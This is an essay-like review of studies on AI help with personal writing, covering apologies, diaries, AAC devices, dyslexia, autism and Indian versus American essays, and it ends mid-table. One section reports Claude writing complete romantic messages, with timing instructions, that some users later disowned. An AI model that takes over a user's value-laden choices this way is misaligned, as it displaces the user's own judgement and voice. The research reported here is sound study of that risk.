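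Disclosure affects recipients as well as the sender's reputation. The best argument for it is that recipients act on how much effort they think a message took. If Daniel forgives Mara partly because he imagines her struggling to find the words, he has relied on something that did not happen. Disclosure would let him decide how much that matters to him. If people who used AI usually said so, recipients would also have less reason to doubt messages that don't mention it.

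There are also good arguments for not disclosing AI help. People have long asked a spouse or friend to look over a difficult letter without mentioning it to the recipient, and a short disclosure can mislead as much as silence does. "I used AI" can mean that AI corrected two commas or that it generated the entire text, and a recipient who assumes the worst will underestimate what the sender put in. The penalty also falls on people who use AI because they find writing hard, and who may be as sincere as fluent writers. If Mara would otherwise have sent a clumsy apology that made matters worse, or none at all, Daniel may be better off with the one he got.

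The strength of these arguments depends on how much the AI did. Someone who had a chatbot fix the spelling has hardly misled anyone by not mentioning it, and Glikson and Asscher's findings suggest that recipients would not mind much. When a chatbot wrote an entire apology, the recipient has the strongest claim to know, but the sender also has the most to lose by telling them. Lee suggests rewriting such a message in one's own words before sending it, and being honest about the shared drafting if the recipient asks. This is a sensible compromise, though Lee acknowledges that nobody has tested it.

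A more precise disclosure, such as "I worked out what I wanted to say and had AI tidy it up," might help because it would answer doubts about both effort and sincerity, at least if the recipient believed it. The limited-use results give some reason for optimism, but different phrasings failed in the work experiments. Future studies could usefully compare specific, truthful disclosures in messages between people who know each other.

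### People who wrote every word themselves

Recipients can also penalise someone who didn't use AI, because the signs they rely on are often wrong. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* cites research in which people took wordy language and grammatical errors as signs of AI. It defines "perceptual harm" as harm to writers when others believe or suspect that they used AI. In its experiments with profiles of invented freelance writers, participants rated the writing lower and were less likely to hire the writer when they suspected AI use. The experiments found only limited evidence that participants suspected some social groups more than others.

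Grammatical errors, which once suggested carelessness, now seem to suggest that a person wrote the message. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on how the meaning of typos is changing and describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult. Nicole Ellison of the University of Michigan had earlier found that people counted typos against a writer, particularly in online dating. But a typo is weak evidence of human writing, since anyone can add one to an AI draft or ask a chatbot to include one.

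Some people look for signs of AI use as a hobby. For *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Mink, whose team analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit communities that try to identify AI-generated images, videos and texts. De Vos also describes disputes in publishing over software that claims to detect AI writing, because a false positive can damage an author's reputation.

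Molnar told Dolan that some instructors have become overzealous and see AI in writing that may be entirely human. Molnar also mentioned a growing number of high-profile lawsuits by students whose colleges failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. University teachers may therefore be too suspicious, while the email experiments suggest that friends and colleagues are not suspicious enough. Molnar's team is now testing whether high stakes make people more vigilant, or whether people start to look for AI only after someone has deceived them.

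A suspicion that AI helped is hard to disprove. Drafts and version histories can help a student, but hardly anyone keeps the drafts of a birthday message, and showing them to a friend would be odd. Writers may instead change how they write. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that professional content creators already have this fear. A person who has always used long dashes might give them up, or leave a sentence rough that they would once have polished, and so write a little less like themselves to convince readers that the words are their own.

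## What happens when AI helps with diaries and intimate messages?

A diary's only reader is usually its writer, who has nobody to convince and little need for the better phrasing a chatbot might bring to a clumsy apology. People keep diaries partly to remember things and partly because, as Charles Taylor argued, putting a feeling into words can show them what the feeling is. If much of the value lies in looking for the words, a model that supplies them may take away the reason for writing.

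People write love letters, vows and eulogies for an audience, but they may also discover what someone means to them while trying to say it.

### What writing about feelings does

Psychologists have studied this kind of writing since 1986, when James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked 46 students to write for 15 minutes on four consecutive days. *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology* reports that students who wrote about both the facts of a traumatic event and their feelings about it visited a health centre less often over the next six months.

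Researchers have struggled to repeat that success. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, count three meta-analyses that found benefits and three that found none. The largest, covering 146 studies, found a small benefit. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* reports that the psychological effects were mixed and often brief, and that in several studies participants felt worse at first.

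Rude and colleagues suspected that the results vary because some people put much more into the writing than others. They had 833 students write on three days about a painful event or, in a control group, about how they used their time. Two weeks later, depression scores differed between the groups only among students who had written longer essays. Among those students, the standard instructions did no better than the control task, but a version that also told students that painful emotions are normal and encouraged curiosity about them did help. Students chose how much to write, so those who wrote more may have differed in other ways too.

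It isn't clear why expressive writing sometimes helps. *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* lists several proposed explanations, including reorganising one's thoughts and getting used to a painful memory by returning to it. If people benefit from reorganising their thoughts, a model that does this for them could leave them with a neat entry but little benefit. If they benefit from staying with the memory, it may matter less who words the sentences, as long as the writer doesn't finish sooner. Good prose doesn't seem to matter under either explanation, and people are usually told not to worry about spelling, grammar or sentence structure.

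### Diaries with suggested sentences

In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave 24 students in South Korea a diary program that could write sentences for them. It used HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model comparable to GPT-3. Students could type keywords, such as "chores, tired, roommate", or ask for a sentence to follow what they had written. Either way, they saw up to five suggestions and could click one to add it. Over ten days they wrote 215 entries and requested suggestions 932 times, but added one less than half the time.

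Students who asked the AI more often to suggest a next sentence tended to write longer entries, but those who accepted more suggestions did not. Reading the suggestions may have given students more to say, although students with more to say may also have asked for suggestions more often.

One student, who fed street cats as a volunteer, received the sentence "I hope cats live a long and healthy life" and realised they had been thinking the same thing without noticing. They remembered the moment as striking. But almost anyone who feeds street cats would agree with that sentence, and agreeing with a thought can feel much like recognising it as one's own.

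For other students, the program's wording replaced what they had meant to write. One sat down with thoughts and emotions about the day but said that after reading the suggestions, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." Another found that the DiaryMate entries, compared with their ordinary diary, sometimes read like "someone else's story". The suggestions could also end an entry too early, as when one student wanted to go deeper but the program offered a closing sentence. Kim and colleagues had no group that wrote unaided and drew these accounts from interviews, so the study shows that both outcomes occur but not how often.

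Some students also liked having a reader that was not a person. They said they wrote more honestly because nobody would judge them, and a few felt comforted by suggestions that made them feel understood.

The design of EXPC Lab's *Augmentiary*, a project that ran until the end of 2025, makes it harder to adopt an AI suggestion without thinking. People first write in their own words, and can then select a passage to see up to three first-person interpretations of it by GPT-4o mini. Each interpretation ends with an ellipsis for the writer to continue. The program highlights any text it inserts, and the highlight fades as the writer changes the words. In an earlier trial with eight diary keepers, participants immediately rejected AI text that altered their facts or intentions.

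Twenty-five people used the finished version for four weeks. Most said it helped them think further. Interpretations that fit badly were sometimes useful too, because people worked out what they did feel by objecting to an overly cheerful reading of their day. Some worried they would start choosing only the interpretations they wanted to hear. The researcher who built the system also ran the study, so participants may have been less critical of it in interviews than they would have been with a stranger.

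Other programs leave the writer much less to do. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 13 systems that support journaling, three of which generate the journal automatically. One of these, AutoJournaling, summarises a continuous series of screenshots from a person's phone and infers feelings from them. Someone might learn a good deal from such an entry, but by reading it rather than writing it.

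### Diaries with questions

A program can also ask questions and leave all the writing to the user. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) argues that tools for thinking should refuse to write for the user. Its main example is a journaling program for actors, who often write diaries in the voice of a character they are rehearsing. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Actor's Note*, tested this program with 29 actors over 14 days. The program read the script and offered three questions a day. Each actor also spent part of the study writing without it. The questions made it easier to start writing, and the actors reported exploring their characters more fully.

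In a pilot with eight other actors, one had not realised how central an uncle was to the character until a question drew attention to him. Another had a topic in mind and was disappointed when the program didn't suggest it. Several warned that basic questions about a character's motives could unsettle an actor shortly before a performance. So questions can direct a writer's attention, and even do harm, when the program writes none of the answer. But these diaries were written for fictional characters, and an actor can revise a mistaken view of a character more easily than a person can revise a mistaken view of their own marriage.

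Studies of people writing about their own lives have mostly been small. MindfulDiary, a 2024 system, helped psychiatric patients keep journals. *Applying and Evaluating Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024) describes a four-week trial of the system with 28 patients who had major depression. Another program, MindScape, based its questions on data from students' phones, such as how much they had walked or slept. Twenty students used it for eight weeks and reported better well-being, but the study had no comparison group that wrote without AI-generated questions.

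Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026), in *Not All Nudges Land*, later compared 369 MindScape entries with phone data from the days before and after each one. No feature of the writing predicted changes in behaviour across all the entries. Among entries that stated an intention to change something, those followed by a change were longer, with a median of 45 words against about 25, and used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Mehjabin and colleagues call this result exploratory. It resembles Rude and colleagues' finding about longer essays and has the same weakness, since people who are determined to change may simply write more about it.

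A randomised trial suggests that guided reflection can also change what people conclude. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an experiment by Soh and others in which people reflected on their careers over four days. Some talked to a GPT-4o agent, while others answered a fixed series of questions in writing and ended each activity by summarising their main themes. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. That might be good if the conversations exposed real doubts, but bad if they created them. Writing summaries may also have strengthened the other group's commitment, since people had to put what they wanted into their own words.

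*Letters from Future Self* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 36 young adults explored their careers for a week by exchanging letters with an imagined future self. Those who did the exercise without AI found it demanding but described deep reflection. Those who received the future self's letters from a model were more engaged and also described contemplative insights. Those who chatted with the model ended up with more specific plans. The groups seem to have gained different things, so "better reflection" may be too vague a standard for comparing them.

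### Questions and suggested sentences compared

The most direct comparison comes from *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), in which 401 people wrote either a private reflection on what they were grateful for or a letter thanking a particular person. An assistant based on GPT-4o asked half of them open questions when they requested one or stopped writing for 20 seconds. It offered the other half autocomplete suggestions after a pause of about one second. After one participant typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me."

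Most measures of well-being improved in all groups. People who received questions felt more strongly that the text was a human's work, but those who received suggestions found their tool easier to use and had larger gains in positive mood. Among people with autocomplete, those who accepted more suggestions liked the tool more and felt less ownership and control. The kind of help did not significantly affect how much people revealed about themselves, at least as rated by another model.

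The mood result seems to count against the idea that the benefit comes from finding one's own words. Accepting a warm sentence about one's father may be enough to make a person feel warmer towards him. But people may simply have enjoyed using an easy tool, which could have lifted their mood for a few minutes, and some participants overlooked the questions altogether. All the groups had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than writing alone. Gratitude is also a fairly easy case, because someone who sits down to thank a parent usually knows roughly what they feel. The result might differ for someone who can't tell whether they are angry or ashamed.

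### Messages that senders regretted

People who get AI help with an intimate message can find out quickly, and sometimes painfully, whether they stand by it. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used the company's own models to classify conversations from one week in December 2025 and summarise common patterns, so they did not have to read individual chats.

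One pattern Anthropic looked for was "action distortion potential", which means that a user largely hands over to the AI an action that depends on their values. Asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and leaving many decisions to the AI counted as severe. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 6,000 was severe. The most common form was a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

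In about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018%), Sharma and colleagues also found signs that people had acted against their own values. This figure covers all kinds of action, not only sending messages. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped with. Many regretted the message, often straight away, and felt that it had not really come from them. The study illustrates this with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which a model chose to convey the pattern without quoting anyone exactly.

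The true number could be much higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the sender came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who regrets a eulogy has little reason to do that. But the classifiers also make mistakes, and when expressed regret is this rare, even a few false positives can inflate the total.

It is harder to tell whether the senders regretted the wording or the result. Many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse argument, and people also regret messages like that when they wrote every word themselves. A sender whose AI-assisted message got a loving reply might never have asked whether it sounded like them. The study didn't compare these messages with unaided ones, so it can't show that AI help makes regret more likely. It does show that some people object to the wording because it feels foreign, and not only because the message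 turned out badly.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values. Part of that drop is due to the method, because expressions of regret counted as signs. Still, the ratings suggest users often welcome a ready-made message when they receive it. By Frankfurt's standard, a person who sends a draft and disowns it an hour later never fully identified with it, even if they approved every line.

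Most people in the vow-editing experiment by Baumler's team were happy to keep working from AI drafts, but their vows had no real recipient, so they had little reason to regret using AI.

### Do the words have to be one's own?

People seem able to learn what they feel from someone else's words, although a strict view of articulation holds that they must find the words themselves. A friend may say "you sound more hurt than angry" and be right. Therapists offer phrases for things their clients have struggled to name, and a mourner may understand their grief better after reading a poem from two centuries ago.

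In each of these cases, though, the person still has something to do. They can tell the friend "no, not hurt, embarrassed", and that correction may be their most accurate description of the feeling. The mourner has to work out which of the poem's lines fit and why, because the poet knew nothing about them. Accepting an autocomplete suggestion takes less work. It is already in the first person and fits the sentence so far. In the gratitude experiment, it appeared after a one-second pause, when a writer might only have begun to look for the word.

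A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Words from other people or a model can help someone understand a feeling if the person tests them against the feeling and is prepared to reject them. This fits the experiences of the Augmentiary users who learned something by disagreeing and the DiaryMate users who wrote more when they browsed more. It also explains how the same program could help one student notice a thought and make another forget their feelings. The mood gains in the gratitude experiment don't contradict it, because feeling better is different from understanding oneself better, and Bui and colleagues mainly measured whether people felt better.

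AI's wording is harder to check in a diary than in a message. If Mara tells Daniel that she has neglected him for years, he can reply that it was one dinner. If she accepts the same sentence in her diary, nobody will correct it, and when she rereads the entry she may take it as a record of what she felt at the time. In the experiment by Zindulka's team, people forgot the source of AI ideas within a week, and diaries can go unread for decades. The student who fed the street cats avoided this problem by putting the model's sentences in quotation marks. They did so because copying the sentences in unmarked made the diary feel as if someone else had written it.

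## Who gains a voice from AI help, and whose voice is flattened?

Most of the diarists in those studies could have written every sentence themselves. Other people turn to AI because writing alone is painfully slow or often goes wrong, and without help they might send a shorter message or none. They include people who speak through a device, people with dyslexia, autistic people dealing with colleagues, and people writing in a second language. Their experiences are the best evidence that AI help can support self-expression, though the model's usual style also replaced part of some people's voice.

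### Speaking through a device

People who can't rely on their own speech may use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak or display what the user types. Some users type by looking at letters on a screen or by pressing a single switch. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute, while typing on a device can be as slow as two. At that speed, a twelve-word sentence takes six minutes to type but about five seconds to say. By then the conversation has usually moved on, and listeners may think less of the person for being slow.

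In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues asked 12 AAC users to try a language model for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and requesting help. When a user answered "How is it going?" with "OK", the model offered fuller replies such as "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants thought this could save them time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. According to *Aging Up AAC* (2024), they were also concerned about models "undermining autonomy". The fuller reply above could do this, since someone who types "OK" may not be doing well.

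*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, typed 29% to 60% faster with it than with ordinary eye-controlled keyboards.

Speed matters most for jokes. *Why So Serious?* (2024) reports interviews with seven AAC users, one of whom described thinking of something funny while halfway through typing something else. Five of them then tried four tools that listened to a conversation and suggested humorous remarks. The tool that let users pick which part of the conversation to joke about matched their intentions best, but nobody rated it helpful, partly because people who used eye gaze or a joystick struggled to scroll through the transcript. The fully automatic tool offered a finished joke, and two of the four people who tried it found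 it helpful. One man called it the best so far "due to simplicity", though he also found it hard to wait for suggestions that might not match what he was thinking.

Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user who led this research, explained the appeal of the automatic tool in Maryland Today's *Should AI Tell a Joke With You or for You?*, saying that "the joke serves as a medium to keep the flow of conversation". A person who joins in with a joke the tool wrote may therefore express more of themselves than one who finishes a better joke too late. Every extra choice also takes work for people with limited movement, so a tool that offers more control can be harder for them to control in practice.

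Weinberg then tested whether a model could learn his own way of talking. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recorded everything he typed in face-to-face conversations for seven months, almost 20,000 messages, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on them. He used its suggestions for the next three months. He grew up speaking Spanish and often mixes it with English, and the model also mixed the two. When he began to tell a Venezuelan acquaintance "Mi research es", it continued "en human computer interaction". He typed eight of the 25 words in that message and felt that the rest expressed what he meant.

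He accepted suggestions in just 153 of 6,564 messages, and rated his control over his voice at 3.9 out of 5. His average speed was 41.7 words a minute when he used suggestions and 31.4 when he did not. That comparison is rough because he chose when to accept them. He also types much faster than many AAC users, so he had less to gain.

The recording changed how he spoke before the model existed. He swore less and avoided dark jokes, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The researchers also filtered out 269 messages, partly because he did not trust a model to swear at the right moment. The model therefore learned a tamer version of his speech. It could also bring up personal details at the wrong time, such as his religious background when he introduced himself to someone at work. Friends who read his screen as he typed saw suggestions he had not accepted,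 and one told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

Frisch and colleagues expect the same doubt to affect other users, because conversation partners may wrongly assume that the AI decides what is said. This mistake is easy to make when users prepare their speech in advance. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine adults who write sentences before a meeting, store them and play them at the right moment. Playing a stored sentence may look to a colleague like accepting an AI suggestion, even though the user may have spent the previous evening choosing each word and correcting the pronunciation.

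### Dyslexia and autism

Besides trouble with spelling, many adults with dyslexia find it hard to put their ideas in order, strike the right tone or start on a blank page. Goodman, Buehler and colleagues (2022) built *LaMPost*, an email editor for them, using LaMDA, an early Google model. It could outline the main ideas of an email, propose a subject line, suggest changes or rewrite a passage, for example to make it more formal. The 19 adults with dyslexia who tested it especially liked the rewriting and the subject lines, but the model's output was often not accurate or good enough for them.

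In interviews before the test, seven adults with dyslexia worried about privacy and about losing control over their work. In the test, however, knowing that the editor used AI did not change how autonomous or expressive participants felt. With 19 participants, the test could have detected only a large difference, so this result is mildly reassuring at best.

LaMDA's errors are a poor guide to what a writer with dyslexia would get today, because models have improved so much since 2022. But someone who reads slowly may be more likely to miss a changed claim in fluent prose, such as Claude Haiku's reversal in the essay on self-driving cars. Goodman and colleagues warned that people with dyslexia may find it harder to judge the quality of a model's writing.

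Autistic people often ask for help with how a message will come across. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers ask two apparent chatbots, GPT-4 and a graduate student posing as one, for advice about communication problems at work. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, and they rated its advice as more helpful (5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.2). The student had no professional training in giving such advice, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than a good adviser. But five participants said they had nobody to turn to about communication at work, so they had no good adviser to use instead.

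A job coach who reviewed the conversations was more critical. GPT-4 told people to be "approachable" without explaining how, and some of its advice amounted to masking, or suppressing autistic traits to fit in. Two participants hesitated to use it in conflicts with colleagues because they wanted to be sure their own voice came across. The study tested advice, not drafting, so participants still had to choose their own words.

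In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts from 2023 to 2025 by people who described themselves as autistic, to study what happens when ChatGPT supplies the words too. One person's first impulse was to write to a colleague, "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week". ChatGPT turned this into a calm message that ended by asking the colleague to take the lead. Others pasted in confusing messages and asked what the sender meant. The person quoted in the title used ChatGPT to "sound less like an AI", presumably because people had found their natural style robotic.

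Another user got such good results that they eventually "couldn't even send an email" without asking ChatGPT what to say. They felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called it "the ultimate masking". These posts can't show how common either experience is, since people mostly post when something has gone very well or very badly. They do suggest that successful help can weaken writers' confidence in their own wording, because each polite reply to a rewritten email gives them another reason to think the original would have failed.

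### Indian and American essays

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on cultural flattening. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their respective countries. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They did not tell the model to favour American topics, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

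The researchers measured similarity by comparing embeddings of Indian and American texts on the same topic. They also trained a program to predict which country a writer came from.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (cosine) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
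| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, so part of the change was the general homogenisation that other studies have found. But AI moved Indians' texts towards unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' texts towards unaided Indian writing, although both shifts were small. The leave requests are the most telling result because they required no Indian or American subject matter. When people wrote them with AI, the program identified the writer's country 60% of the time, hardly better than the 55% it would have scored by guessing "Indian" every time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since AI did not reduce errors more among Indians than among Americans.

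In an essay written without AI, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another participant, who had AI suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, named the Malabar style, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney when written without AI, while one written with it praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

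The essays in each pair are by different people, who might have written differently anyway. Agarwal and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they report that details such as firecrackers and regional kinds of biryani were missing from the assisted essays. Their own assisted examples mention fireworks, oil lamps and Hyderabadi biryani. The evidence that AI changed people's topics is also weak. Sushi appeared in three assisted Indian essays and no unaided ones, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas barely differed, at three of 24 without AI and five of 36 with it.

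Agarwal and colleagues' weakest claim is that AI sped up Americans' writing more than Indians'. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, but the difference between the groups was not reliable. The paper finds an American advantage only when it divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, which lowers the score of anyone who accepts more. If two people both write 24 words a minute, the one who accepts two suggestions scores 12 and the one who accepts six scores 4, even if the suggestions helped neither of them.

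Later work suggests that rewriting a finished text removes fewer cultural features than one might expect from these examples. Navneet and Chandra (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five models process 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with expressions such as "Respected Sir" and the Singaporean "lah". The models' "identity erasure rate" averaged about 10%, ranging from 3.5% to 20.5% across models. The writers of these texts had already chosen their local expressions, whereas autocomplete can suggest wording before a writer has thought of a local expression.

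The trend also began years before ChatGPT. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* found that authors' native languages had been getting harder to detect in research abstracts since neural networks came into use for language processing.

### Who has to edit most

The same suggestion can help a writer and flatten their voice, because a model fills in whatever the writer leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues' tool switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. When one participant typed only "Di", it offered the rest of "Diwali" along with the words "because of", which steered the sentence towards a reason. This saved the writer a few seconds and named the right festival, but the writer still had to supply any details of their own Diwali, and the tool made it easy to stop before adding them.

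People who find typing hardest have the strongest reason to type little, which leaves more for the model to fill in. Someone with a keyboard can replace an unsuitable six-word phrase in a few seconds, but someone who types two words a minute needs three minutes, while everyone else waits. An AAC user quoted in *Why So Serious?* summed up life with a device as "accept is good enough".

Other writers struggle to know what to change, because checking the AI's draft takes the same skill they wanted help with. A person with dyslexia has to read the draft closely, an autistic person has to judge how its tone will strike a colleague, and someone writing in a second language has to notice when a phrase is a cliché.

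Second-language writers may also get worse first drafts. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 freely available models more than 190,000 versions of writing requests that varied in English fluency. The models mirrored the vocabulary and organisation of the requests but not their misspellings, and the least fluent requests got clearly worse answers than the most fluent ones. This mirroring might preserve a writer's voice, but someone who asks for help in hesitant English usually wants a draft in better English.

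The evidence that Indians had to edit more than Americans is weaker than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers call this difference significant, but they tested it on 100 resamples of the same texts, which makes a small gap look much more certain than it is. Given how much the resamples varied, a four-point gap could easily be chance. Indians had also accepted more suggestions, so they had more to change.

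The researchers did not ask participants whether the texts sounded like them. AI wrote about 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. Indian participants may have welcomed the help or settled for suggestions that were close enough.

### A fairer hearing or a false impression?

AI-assisted writers can seem better educated and richer than they are, and readers may more often take them for native speakers. For writers whom readers usually underestimate, this may replace one false impression with another, or it may remove an unfair disadvantage.

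The argument from fairness starts from the premise that fluency is a poor guide to most of what people infer from it. An engineer who reports a cracked beam in awkward English has understood the problem as well as one who writes it up well. If readers mistake awkwardness for confusion, they will misjudge the first engineer, and AI help with the writing makes their judgement more accurate. Native speakers who write easily have always had this advantage, and people with money or well-educated friends could get someone to improve their letters.

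But some readers need to know how well a person writes. A flawless application that the candidate could not have written would mislead a firm hiring an interpreter, but would do no real harm to a firm hiring a welder. Many cases fall in between, such as an office job in which the employee will write every day but can use AI. What the reader is entitled to learn then depends on whether the person will still have AI's help after the decision.

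A text can also misrepresent its writer without making them seem better qualified. Agarwal and colleagues note that some cultures expect formal language towards superiors, so an email with a casual American tone could offend. An Indian boss might respond less favourably to an Indian employee's email because the model made it sound less respectful than the employee intended.

AAC users and autistic people disagree about whether AI help is worth losing some of their own voice. One of the AAC users whom Beneteau and colleagues interviewed rehearses and corrects his device's speech "so they see me as a professional", and Weinberg enjoyed how the suggestions made him "shine" in front of colleagues. Some of the autistic people in Ma and colleagues' study felt relief at no longer having to translate themselves. Others thought they were giving up a distinctive voice, and a few rejected ChatGPT on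 principle, including one who wrote, "Autism is not an excuse to plagiarize the work of others."

*NeuroBridge* (2025) objects that most such tools make the disabled person do the adapting. It instead uses language models to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of expressing things. The autistic person's message stays the same, but an autistic employee can't make a manager use the tool. Asking ChatGPT to soften an email takes a minute and needs nobody else's cooperation, which helps explain why people do it even when they resent having to.

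Second-language writers can face suspicion even if they don't use AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detection software misclassified essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated because their vocabulary and phrasing varied less. To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. They also examined 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2023 and found that abstracts from countries where English is not the native language were easier for a language model to predict. Honest students who write in a second language therefore have a reason to let ChatGPT rewrite their work.

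## Which ways of using AI keep the writer's voice?

A student who asks ChatGPT only to point out stiff sentences keeps much more of their own wording than one who asks it to rewrite the whole essay. Many students already use AI for only some parts of the work. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, found that students habitually used AI at an average of 2.38 stages of the writing process, and that no single stage dominated.

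Writers also choose how much text to accept at a time, whether to give the model samples of their writing, and how much work to do before they ask for help. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, but the evidence on others is mostly what writers say they prefer.

### Planning, wording and revising

For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza and others reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers. They found that people who care about style accept help with planning but resist help with wording. The interviews suggest that people guard whatever they see as their main contribution, which can change from one text to the next. One interviewee, who writes both novels and research papers, felt most ownership of "how sentences are sculpted" in fiction and would not leave that to anyone else. The same writer saw a research paper as "just a write-up", most of which someone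 else could do.

Even grammar correction affects some writers' voices. A novelist who breaks grammatical rules for effect did not want AI to change those choices. A hobbyist who writes fantasy, by contrast, called grammar and spelling "inconsequential". The hobbyist welcomed AI's help with describing settings, which they found difficult, but wrote the characters' dialogue and thoughts without it.

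How writers used AI also depended on how important the text was. One would give AI "almost all the work" on a minor email, but on an important project would treat it like an editor whose changes they could reject. Another lets Gmail complete "Yours sincerely" but finds it ironic, because "You're not being sincere."

These interviews show what writers want to control, which may differ from what makes a text sound like them. All 15 interviewees were aged 18 to 34 and had used ChatGPT, so the sample leaves out people who refuse to write with AI.

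In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 professional writers in genres from romance to biography used AI and then discussed it. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words and could press Tab to see around five sentences suggested by GPT-4. Nearly all said they usually have some direction in mind before they start writing, and they worried that without one they would be more likely to follow the AI's. Most thought AI did the least harm in what one called the "fuzzy area" between a first idea and a developed one. At that stage they used its sentences to help them think rather than as finished text.

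Planning with AI but writing every sentence oneself protects a writer's wording better than their ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, plot ideas from GPT-4 made people's stories more alike. Writers who plan this way may also misjudge later which ideas were theirs, as participants did in the study by Zindulka and colleagues.

Most of the professionals considered AI-assisted work authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by who decided what went into the text, which one writer called "content gatekeeping", rather than by the number of words. This standard resembles Frankfurt's idea of endorsement and has a similar weakness, because it protects a writer's voice only if the writer rejects some suggestions. In the political experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged.

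Hwang and colleagues also asked 30 keen readers, recruited through Reddit, to compare three passages by the same writer, one written alone and two written with AI. The paper's abstract concludes that readers could not distinguish AI-assisted work from unaided work, but the ratings are less clear-cut. Readers rated how likely it was that a human had written each passage alone on a five-point scale. They gave the unaided passages 3.73 and the assisted ones 3.00 and 3.09, and both differences were statistically significant. However, readers could not pick out which parts of a passage the AI had contributed to.

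The comparison was also uneven because the unaided passages were samples the writers had chosen as their most representative work, while they wrote the assisted ones in 20 to 25 minutes during the study. Readers thought the assisted passages preserved the author's voice at least moderately well, but they did not know the authors and had only one short unaided passage to judge by. A friend or regular reader might notice more differences.

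### One sentence at a time

The writers interviewed by Reza's team insisted on suggestions that they could accept, reject or change, and felt they would lose some ownership if AI inserted text directly. The experiment by Lehmann and others supports their view, and the one by Dhillon and colleagues suggests that writers lose less ownership when AI suggests sentences than when it suggests paragraphs.

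The editor built by Zhang and colleagues combines these features and limits each one-sentence suggestion to 30 tokens (words or parts of words). In autumn 2025, 176 people from the United States, Britain and Canada used it to write three texts of at least 200 words each. They had no AI help with an email proposing a business partnership, plain suggestions for a proposal for a new product feature, and suggestions from "Emma", the style-and-tone coach, for a cover letter. GPT-4o generated the suggestions, which the researchers personalised for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

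The first two columns of results compare the AI-assisted texts with the unaided email, and the last compares people who had personalised suggestions with people who did not:

| Measure | Proposal with plain suggestions | Cover letter with Emma | Effect of personalisation |
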